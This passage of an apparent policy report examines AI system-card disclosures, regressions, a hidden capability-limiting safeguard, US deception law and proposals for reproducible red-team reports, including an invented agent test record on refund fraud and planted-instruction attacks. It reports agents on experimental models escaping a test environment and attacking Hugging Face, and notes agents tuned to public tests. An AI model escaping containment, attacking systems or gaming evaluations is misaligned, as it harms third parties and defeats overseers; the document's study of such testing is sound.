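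The other tests are whole conversations. Anthropic's experts describe an imaginary user's personality, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not offered |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
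| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not offered |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

With margins this wide, the drop from 70 percent for Mythos Preview to 58 or 54 could be chance, and Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the model got worse. But Anthropic's experts also read the conversations, and they judged that Mythos 5 handled them slightly worse overall than either older model. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, which is clinically contested advice, and it was more likely than Mythos Preview to attach a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned. (It did respond better to expressions of hopelessness.)

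The system prompt had a much clearer effect. It raised Fable 5's score from 58 to 96 percent, higher than any other model's in the table. So a person in distress on claude.ai probably got better answers from Fable 5 than from its predecessors.

Even there, "largely dealt with" overstates the improvement. Anthropic reports that the new instructions made the contested suggestions and unprompted diagnoses less frequent, but only partly stopped the model from agreeing with users who wanted to avoid professional help. The instructions had less effect on its tendency to accept self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic may have to fix through training.

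### When the fix is in one product's system prompt

A business that uses the model through the API doesn't get the claude.ai system prompt. It writes its own, which may not cover people in distress. Suppose a bank uses Fable 5 to answer questions about debt. Its system prompt covers repayment plans and the bank's tone of voice, but some customers will mention suicide. Nobody has tested Fable 5 with that prompt, and the closest published figure is 58 percent, not 96.

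In 1,000 conversations as difficult as those in the test, the model would respond inappropriately at some point in about 420 at the lower rate and about 40 at the higher one. Most real conversations will be easier, so these figures aren't a forecast, but they show how much protection a customer can lose by moving from Anthropic's app to the API without changing the model.

Anthropic fixed several other problems in the same place:

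- The claude.ai prompt refers people with eating disorders to a working helpline. Without it, the model may still recommend one that has closed.
- The prompt tells Fable 5 not to give doses or combinations of illegal drugs, even when the user asks for help reducing the harm.
- The prompt made the model less willing to write voter messages that pretend to come from local people.

Anthropic is open about this and encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. The bank could adapt the relevant parts of Anthropic's public system prompt, but it would have to test them together with its own instructions. It would also have to keep them up to date, because Anthropic changes its prompts on a different schedule from its models. In a later report on AI in Norway, CAISS advised organisations with high-risk uses to commission independent tests in their own setting,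 and Simula's summary of its view is that system cards "should not be treated as independent safety assurance".

A buyer who read only the executive summary could easily miss all this. The phrase "updates to the claude.ai system prompt" accurately describes the fix, but it helps only readers who know that API customers don't receive that prompt.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the card also described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Users are told, by contrast, when a cybersecurity or biology request is blocked or switched to another model.

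*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the disclosure as a paragraph buried in the card. It was in the introduction's section on new safeguards, where a careful reader would have found it quickly. But the executive summary doesn't mention it, and nothing in Anthropic's list of later edits suggests that it ever did.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. But that figure is an average, and a start-up that trains its own models could have triggered the safeguard every day. This would also have distorted the start-up's own tests, because if Fable 5 gave a poor answer, the testers couldn't have known whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had limited its answer.

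Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. A former Anthropic researcher, Behnam Neyshabur, worried about scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic's argument for secrecy was that people who see a block learn which requests to rephrase, so a visible filter may have to catch more harmless requests to work as well as a hidden one. But customers who know that a tool may secretly weaken its answers in a field have reason to doubt all its answers in that field, even the unweakened ones.

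By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and had said it would make the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. On 11 June, it revised the card, which now describes an ordinary switch to an Opus model. The change log records that the safeguard's behaviour changed, but not that the original version was hidden from users. Simula criticises the covert safeguard in a piece written after the government's order of 12 June, but does not mention that Anthropic had already withdrawn it.

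### Similar regressions in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5

CAISS regards quiet regressions as an industry-wide problem and points to comparable ones in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that the model "performs on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking" on its tests of disallowed content. On a scale where 1 is best, some of its scores were higher than GPT-5.4-Thinking's and others were lower.

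| Category | GPT-5.4-Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Violence | 0.831 | 0.846 |

If the score is the share of acceptable answers, the failure rate on self-harm roughly tripled, from 1.3 to 4.1 percent. OpenAI said the regressions in "most categories" were not statistically significant, but it did not name the categories where they were. To its credit, it investigated the fall in the hate score and traced it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. That drop therefore seems to come from a flaw in the test.

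Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5's drop to 96.3 percent on prompt injection also put it slightly below the older GPT-5.2-Thinking, which scored 97.1 percent. He found OpenAI's analysis inadequate and thought GPT-5.4-Thinking's near-perfect score was too high for a realistic test.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their weak results easy to miss in different ways. OpenAI put its "on par" claim directly beneath its table, so readers can check it against the scores, but gave them little help in judging which declines matter. Anthropic gave margins of error for self-harm and described what its experts had seen in the conversations, but UK AISI's 14 percent appears more than a hundred pages after the summary.

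## When a safety claim becomes deceptive in law

A company can publish a bad result on page 200 of a system card and still deceive its customers under US law. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

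The FTC can find a claim deceptive without proving that anyone meant to mislead, and sometimes without finding a false sentence. Its 1983 statement on deception warned that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false meaning.

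In the earlier example, attackers hijacked the email assistant on 1 percent of attempts with a filter on and 6 percent with it off. Suppose the vendor advertises that the assistant "stops 99 percent of attacks", but the standard subscription doesn't include the filter, and only the system card explains this. The figure is correct with the filter on, but a reasonable customer would assume it described the standard subscription, and six times as many successful attacks would matter to most buyers. The vendor could probably avoid the problem by adding "with our optional filter" to the advertisement.

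The rule has less effect on companies that say little. An omission is usually deceptive when it turns a statement into a half-truth, so a vendor that never mentions prompt injection has probably not deceived anyone about it. Vague praise such as "world-class safety" also tends not to count as deceptive, because nobody could test it.

### Evidence before the claim

A seller also needs evidence for an objective claim before making it, so a company can break the rule with a claim that later turns out to be true. The FTC called this evidence a "reasonable basis" in a second policy statement in 1984. If an advertisement refers to a certain level of proof, for example with the words "tests show", the seller must have at least that much. Otherwise, the amount required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

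The law on deceptive claims is easy to apply to a developer that advertises jailbreak resistance without having tested it, but much harder to apply to one that tested a near-final checkpoint for a week, because experts don't agree on how much red-teaming is enough. Feffer and colleagues found no consensus even on what counts as red-teaming.

These rules give business buyers some protection. The FTC has often acted on behalf of small firms and institutions. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-assisted weapon scanners, of exaggerating what they could detect, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. But the FTC takes the intended audience's knowledge into account, so it would judge an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors would understand. It may likewise expect a bank's security team to read a safety claim more carefully than a chatbot subscriber would.

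Buyers also can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order issued over an earlier one. State laws let many customers sue, though some exclude large companies. In Texas, a business with assets of $25 million or more doesn't count as a consumer, so it has to rely on its contract or on the ordinary law of misrepresentation. The state attorney general can still act when the misled customers are large institutions, and did so in 2024 for a group of hospitals.

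### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. Hallucinations are statements that the AI makes up, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. His office said its investigation had found that the company's error-rate figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its error rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, and Pieces paid no penalty.

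By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without a single severe error to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above 1 in 100,000. If a doctor took five minutes to check each one, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years full-time. An automated judge would be cheaper, but its own errors would matter a great deal when the claimed rate is this low.

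Under the settlement, Pieces must define any such metric it uses in marketing and explain how it calculated the result. It can instead hire an independent auditor, as long as its marketing matches the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limits and harmful uses of its products, and describe the type of data used to train the models. These duties last five years, though Pieces could ask to end them earlier.

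### Workado and its 98 percent

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent tests had found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose writing, close to the 50 percent that random guessing would get on an even mix of human and AI texts.

According to the FTC, Workado told customers that the model behind its tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when it had been trained to classify only academic writing. A shopkeeper checking a product description or an editor checking a blog post was therefore using the tool on text it had not been trained to classify.

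Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. It paid nothing, but breaking the order could have cost it up to $53,088 per violation at 2025 rates.

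### What carries over to red-teaming

Pieces and Workado advertised how often their products made mistakes in ordinary use, not under attack, so neither case concerned red-teaming. Both companies settled without admitting the allegations. No judge ruled on them, so the settlements are not binding precedent.

Still, the faults the regulators objected to can also occur in the use of red-team results. According to the FTC, Workado's evidence did not fit the use for which the company sold its tool. A software firm would have the same problem if it built a browser agent on the API and advertised it with Anthropic's figure for Anthropic's own browser products, which are better protected. The Fable 5 launch post raises a similar question because it cited 1,000 hours of testing spent almost entirely on another model, though Anthropic explained the difference in the system card.

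The Pieces settlement is the more useful guide to wording safety claims. A hospital can't interpret a rate of "severe" hallucinations without knowing what counted as severe, and a company has the same problem with "no universal jailbreak" if "universal" is undefined. A developer that followed the settlement's terms would publish its definition of a successful attack and the number of attempts allowed next to the percentage it reports.

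But red-team figures are harder to prove wrong. Anyone with a set of human and AI texts can measure a detector's accuracy, whereas an attack success rate depends on the attacker. A stronger attacker later succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in computer use, but that didn't make Anthropic's earlier 0 percent attack success rate false. A regulator would have a better case against how a company described its test than against the number.

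### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is investigating the largest AI developers. It opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Ruberry's *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI agents getting out of control. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the early coverage, adds that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts but had not named any specific conduct.

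On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency can issue before deciding whether to sue. CBS News also covered the demands in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), but most of what is public about their contents comes from one unnamed source in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). The source said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

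The FTC's request for marketing materials matters most to buyers. With those and the internal records on safeguards, the FTC could compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, which outsiders can't do from a system card. However, the investigation seems to have started from incidents in which AI agents attacked other computer systems, and the FTC may never examine a red-team figure. It has not accused either company of deception.

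### The suits against OpenAI

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI in their own states' courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They allege that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others.

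According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), one of the states' allegations is that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. As reported, this allegation concerns OpenAI's general assurances and doesn't appear to be based on a particular published test. To prove it, the states would have to identify what OpenAI told users and show how reasonable users understood it.

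The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models. The title of the Arizona Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, refers to deception, although much of the dispute is about how the product behaves.

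OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) has the fullest version of the statement, in which OpenAI mentioned parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. OpenAI added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted rules for the entire industry. It was defending its safeguards more than anything it had told customers about its tests.

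OpenAI may also argue that the product has changed. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. The timing matters less to the deception claim than to the safety claim, because a statement that misled customers in May did so even if the product improved in August.

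Other states have sued separately. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains that Florida wants the court, among other things, to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) records that the state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. Texas, which settled with Pieces two years earlier, has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer-protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

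California's suit, filed in November, is more specific about testing. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that those statements were misleading to customers as well as the public, and that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

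No court has ruled on these allegations. If California proves them, that would show that OpenAI had misdescribed how it runs its tests, which would give buyers reason to doubt other things they can't check. It would not show that any attack success rate in a system card was wrong, because the allegations concern unreleased models with some or all of their safeguards removed.

### SB 53's rule on misleading statements

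California also regulates some of these statements directly through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk.

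Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, and they must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

The ban on misleading statements exempts those a company made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. If a developer reported a clean result in June and learned of a flaw in July, the exception would probably cover the June report but not the same claim repeated in August without checking.

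Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements covers smaller ones too. For a company with billions in revenue, bad publicity would probably hurt more than a $1 million penalty.

SB 53 is much narrower than ordinary consumer law. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

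A false claim that no jailbreak had gotten a model to help with biological weapons could easily fall under the law. A claim about prompt injection in an email assistant almost never would, even though most business buyers care more about prompt injection. It is less clear whether the law covers claims about hacking, because a criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step is arguably providing human oversight. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model under the law, however capable it is.

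### Would liability make companies publish less?

Critics often object that liability punishes the companies that disclose most. CAISS criticized Anthropic for regressions that Anthropic had published itself, whereas Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x that anyone could call misleading. A company lawyer comparing the two might well advise disclosing less.

The objection is right about details that developers publish voluntarily. No US deception law requires a developer to publish its attack success rate after 200 attempts, or to report that a new model did worse than the old one. If regulators treated every imperfect figure as a violation, developers would drop these details first, leaving buyers with vague claims that nobody can test.

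Deception law penalises a gap between what a customer reasonably understood and what was true, not a bad result in itself. A company can close that gap by explaining more. The system card for Fable 5 protects Anthropic legally better than a shorter card would have, because it states which tests used which model. The legal risk is greater in the launch post and the sales slide, which omit that explanation, so a sensible lawyer would concentrate on those.

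SB 53 also limits how much a large developer can withhold by requiring it to publish a summary of catastrophic risks. The good-faith exception lets the developer be candid in that summary with less legal risk. A similar exception would be worth having for ordinary red-team results, as long as the company had published the model version, test setup and known limits with the figure.

Events since October don't support a strong version of the objection. Within five weeks of the eight states' suits and the FTC's demands, OpenAI had published two addenda on its GPT-6 models and a new system card for GPT-6.2. This is weak evidence, because the company had probably already planned those documents, and outsiders can't see what its lawyers removed. A better test would be whether later cards still report regressions and results at several attempt budgets.

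### What a buyer can put in the contract

A system card that a buyer relies on when it signs a contract may have no legal effect between the buyer and the seller. Standard software terms usually provide the service "as is", and many state that the contract replaces anything the seller said before. The buyer can avoid this if the contract includes the results it relied on and the seller confirms them as facts.

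Few developers would promise that nobody will ever jailbreak a model, and such a promise would be worth little. But they know which snapshot they tested, whether the filter was on and how many attempts the attackers had, so they can easily confirm these details. A buyer can learn something useful from a seller's refusal to do so.

| Term to ask for | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|
| The snapshot, safeguards and attempt budget behind each safety figure the seller has cited | The figure describes a different version or setup |
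| A list of the tested safeguards that the buyer will not receive | The buyer gets the model without its protection |
| Notice of changes to the model, filters, routing or standing instructions | Silent updates |
| Permission to red-team the buyer's own deployment | Terms of service that restrict benchmarking |
| Confidential disclosure of serious findings that remain unfixed | A summary kinder than the findings |
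| The right to leave and recover prepaid fees if a stated fact was wrong or a change makes the product less safe | Limits on damages in the standard terms |

The right to end the contract is probably worth more to the buyer than a right to damages. Software contracts often cap damages at the fees for a set period, which could be far less than the cost of leaked customer records. The buyer would also have to prove that the misdescribed test caused the loss. To end the contract, the buyer only has to show that the stated fact was wrong, or that the product did worse on a test both sides had agreed on.

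The buyer should be able to repeat that test. A hospital might agree with its supplier to run 500 attacks on the hospital's own patient chatbot before signing and again after each change the supplier reports, and to treat a rise of more than three percentage points in the attack success rate as a reason to end the contract. If the starting rate is 2 percent, a rise that large would almost never happen by chance. The hospital should keep some of the attacks secret from the supplier.

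Large customers can negotiate such terms, and the US government can demand them for whole categories of purchase. A small firm that signs up on a website usually has to accept the standard terms. It can still email the sales team before paying, ask which version and safeguards a figure refers to, and keep the reply. If the reply was wrong, it would be useful evidence in a misrepresentation claim or a complaint to a regulator.

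A software firm that builds a product on a model and copies the developer's safety figure into its own brochure is making a claim to its own customers, and it needs a reasonable basis for that claim. The developer's system card may provide that basis for the model itself, but not for the firm's product, which uses different instructions and tools.

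## Proposals for standard, reproducible red-team reports

When a buyer asks different sellers for the model version, safeguards and limit on attempts behind their red-team results, the answers may not be comparable. Several research groups have designed standard reports to prevent this.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks testers to report the circumstances of a test, such as who paid for it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference require evidence for safety claims in the papers it publishes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard form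 for outsiders to report flaws they find in released systems.

| Proposal | Applies to | What it would disclose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Question sets about chemical and biological weapons | Exact version, safeguards, prompting, grading, uncertainty, what would change the developer's conclusion | Red-teaming |
| Audit Cards | Any evaluation | Who the testers were, how the company chose and paid them, their access and time, when the results expire | Proof that the entries are true |
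| NeurIPS tiers | Safety claims in conference papers | Each claim, the system tested, the evidence and who may see it | System cards and launch posts |
| Flaw reports | One flaw in a released system | Product, version, route of access, possible harm | How often attacks succeed |

### What the proposals would have changed

McCaslin and colleagues left red-teaming out of the first version of STREAM, but most of their questions also apply to red-team reports. A developer using the checklist names the exact model version behind every result. If OpenAI had done that throughout its o1 system card, readers wouldn't have needed an employee's posts to learn that some scores came from an earlier checkpoint. The developer also states which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

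*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the checklist with three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published before it existed. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. None included a sample question, full details of how testers had prompted the model, or a description of what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

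One of their examples shows how a small omission can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. The model picked one answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader could still have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

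Staufer and colleagues rated how thoroughly 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 covered nine topics, on a scale of 0 to 2. The average score was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid them. No report specified when its results would stop applying, for example after further training or a change to a filter.

Under the NeurIPS proposal, authors would list every claim that a model is safe enough and publish the evidence by default. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the evidence and publish a short assessment. If the panel couldn't see the evidence either, the authors could mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model was fit for release. This last rule is the best part of the proposal, because it ties the strength of a claim to how well other people can check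 it.

Authors would also have to say whether they tested the product or a stand-in. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 omits this. But the conference can impose rules only on its own papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies want the legitimacy of peer review. The companies probably do want it for their research, but much less for their sales material.

Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for people who find flaws in AI models. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that one form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most identified the model only by name, although developers said they also needed the version and whether the reporter had used a website, the API or another company's product. The proposed form has six required questions, and a reporter can send the completed report to several developers at once. This helps because the same jailbreak may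 work on many models and there is little evidence that developers share reports with rivals.

In ordinary software security, the finder of a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many AI weaknesses have no known fix, so finders may have to wait longer and involve more organisations. They suggest recording a general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate flaw within it. This would prevent a common misunderstanding, in which buyers assume that a developer who has blocked one published attack has removed the underlying weakness.

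### Why the testers' instructions belong in the report

These proposals pay little attention to the instructions developers give their red teams. In November 2026, Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 "security theater" critique, and his co-authors published evidence that these instructions matter. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm.

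They then ran an experiment using instructions from five real exercises. An AI model rewrote each exercise's instructions for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An AI attacker turned each set into 100 attacks and tried each attack on five models with public weights, for a total of 22,500 attempts. The attacker and its method stayed the same throughout. Another AI model graded the answers, and 20,812 usable results remained after technical failures.

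Averaged over the levels of detail, about 13 percent of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm, and about 20 percent when they named psychological harm. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the risk area multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. From a starting rate of 17 percent, changing the risk area would raise the attack success rate to about 20 percent, and changing the target model would raise it to about 21 percent.

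The risk area mattered nearly as much as the model, but neither effect was large. The comparison probably understates how much a buyer's choice of model matters, because three of the five targets were Mistral models and the other two were GLM models. Three risk areas and five models are also too few for precise estimates. The main patterns still held when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker and as a target.

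The precision of the instructions also mattered. Against GLM-5.2, 13.9 percent of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3 percent when they named a specific poison. Some of the extra successes may have been less serious, since the success rate did not measure severity. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4 percent when they did not. This is weaker evidence, because the examples came with particular source texts that also differed in other ways.

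A company could therefore lower its published rate with little effort by rewriting the instructions, without improving the model. Publishing the instructions would let readers see this. If the exact wording would help attackers, the company can describe it instead, for example by stating which harms it named and whether it gave examples.

### A one-page record for a customer-service agent

Suppose a software firm sells an agent to an online furniture shop to answer customers and issue refunds. The firm tested the agent from 2 to 6 November 2026. All the details below are invented.

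| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model snapshot of 14 September 2026, with version 12 of the shop's system prompt |
| Safeguards | Filter against hidden instructions, on as sold; second run with it off |
| Scaffold | Reads orders, emails and product reviews; sends emails; issues refunds up to €100 |
| Testers' instructions | Get a refund the shop's rules forbid, or make the agent obey text planted in an email or review; three examples supplied |
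| Not examined | Abusive language, unsafe product advice, customers in distress |
| Attacker | AI attacker that adapts to refusals; two contractors paid by the seller wrote its starting attacks in three days |
| Attempt budget | 20 per scenario, all used even after a success |
| Scenarios | 60 for refund fraud, 60 for hidden instructions |
| Success rule | Money or customer data leaves the shop; unsent drafts don't count |
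| Results, filter on | Refund fraud: 9 of 60 scenarios, 31 of 1,200 attempts. Hidden instructions: 3 of 60 scenarios, 5 of 1,200 attempts |
| Results, filter off | Refund fraud: 10 of 60 scenarios. Hidden instructions: 21 of 60 scenarios |
| Previous version, filter on | Refund fraud: 6 of 60 scenarios. Hidden instructions: 4 of 60 scenarios |
| Uncertainty, filter on | 95 percent intervals for scenarios: 8 to 26 percent for refund fraud, 2 to 14 percent for hidden instructions |
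| Grader error, filter on | AI grader flagged 40 attempts; people rejected 5. They read 300 of the other 2,360 and found one missed success, included above |
| Failed runs, filter on | 48 attempts crashed; the seller repeated them |
| Changes since the test | On 20 November the seller raised the refund limit to €200 and updated the filter. It repeated the hidden-instruction test (4 of 60 scenarios) but not the refund test |
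| Expiry | Any change to the model, system prompt, tools or filter, or 1 May 2027 |

The seller could truthfully advertise from these results that 99.6 percent of hidden-instruction attacks fail. But the shop can see from the record that an attacker with 20 tries got through in 3 of 60 scenarios, and that refund fraud, which the filter hardly affects, is the bigger problem. The refund result is already out of date under the seller's own expiry rule.

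The grader entry matters because a high accuracy figure can hide missed successes. People checked 300 attempts and found one success that the grader had missed, so the 2,060 attempts nobody read may contain about seven more, although one miss is too few for a reliable estimate. If there are seven more, the grader missed nearly a fifth of the successful attacks. The seller could still truthfully call it more than 99 percent accurate, because almost all attempts fail and the grader usually marks those correctly.

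The record also lists crashed runs, because a seller that counted them as resisted attacks would get a lower attack success rate. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported failed or skipped runs alongside the main score.

### Re-running, new attacks and re-grading

An outsider could check the seller's figures by re-running the test with the same scenarios and settings on the same snapshot, but only if the seller shares its attacks and the snapshot is still available. Even then, the model's answers will vary. If each attempt at a scenario has a 1 percent chance of success, a run of 20 independent attempts has about an 18 percent chance of breaking it, so two careful runs will disagree about that scenario about 30 percent of the time. The outsider should compare the overall rates and not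 expect the same nine scenarios to break.

Tests of agents are especially hard to reproduce. Masters and colleagues note that a new software library, a changed tool or a different numerical precision on the host's servers can alter an agent's behaviour before anyone repeats the test. Long tasks are also expensive to run twice.

The shop learns more about its own risk by repeating the test with new attacks. Testers keep the same success rule and attempt budget but write new scenarios, and they can test the current product after the old snapshot is no longer available. A worse result doesn't prove that the seller misreported the first one, because the new attacks may be stronger, as Gray Swan's later attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were.

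The third option, re-grading stored transcripts, doesn't require the model. Anyone with the transcripts can apply a different success rule or grader to the same answers, even if the model has been withdrawn or would answer differently when run again. If the shop thinks an unsent draft containing another customer's address should count as a failure, it can recalculate the result itself.

Re-grading can greatly change a result. When Masters and colleagues changed only the scoring rules for stored outputs, scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. On one benchmark, switching graders reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another set of stored records, 20.6 percent of the agent responses certified as safe involved forbidden tool calls. Nobody could have found those calls if the researchers had kept only the agents' final answers.

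However, re-grading covers only the old version and the attacks someone tried on it. Storing complete transcripts makes a seller's past claims much easier to check, but the shop still needs new attacks to test the product it uses now.

### What developers can object to

Developers have good reason not to publish working attacks, but that doesn't justify withholding the version tested or the attempt budget, since most of the record contains no attacks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. A seller could also put these details in a confidential annex to the contract.

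Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of what readers could learn from a confidential review. The panel supports a claim about weapons but notes that the AI judge disagreed with most human graders about 8 percent of the time, and that the authors hadn't allowed for this. Readers would learn about the weakness without seeing any dangerous prompts. They would have to trust the panel, though, and many people qualified to serve on it have ties to the companies it would review. The proposal would exclude panel members who had recently worked with a company or taken its money.

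Developers can also train a model on a fixed test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example and keeping the rest private, which shows readers what the test is like without giving away the answers. A tester could go further and keep two sets of similar difficulty, one public and one private. If an agent resists 59 of 60 public scenarios but only 45 of 60 private ones, someone has probably tuned it to the public set. A developer may see the private scenarios whenever someone runs them on its servers, so testers have to replace them from time to time.

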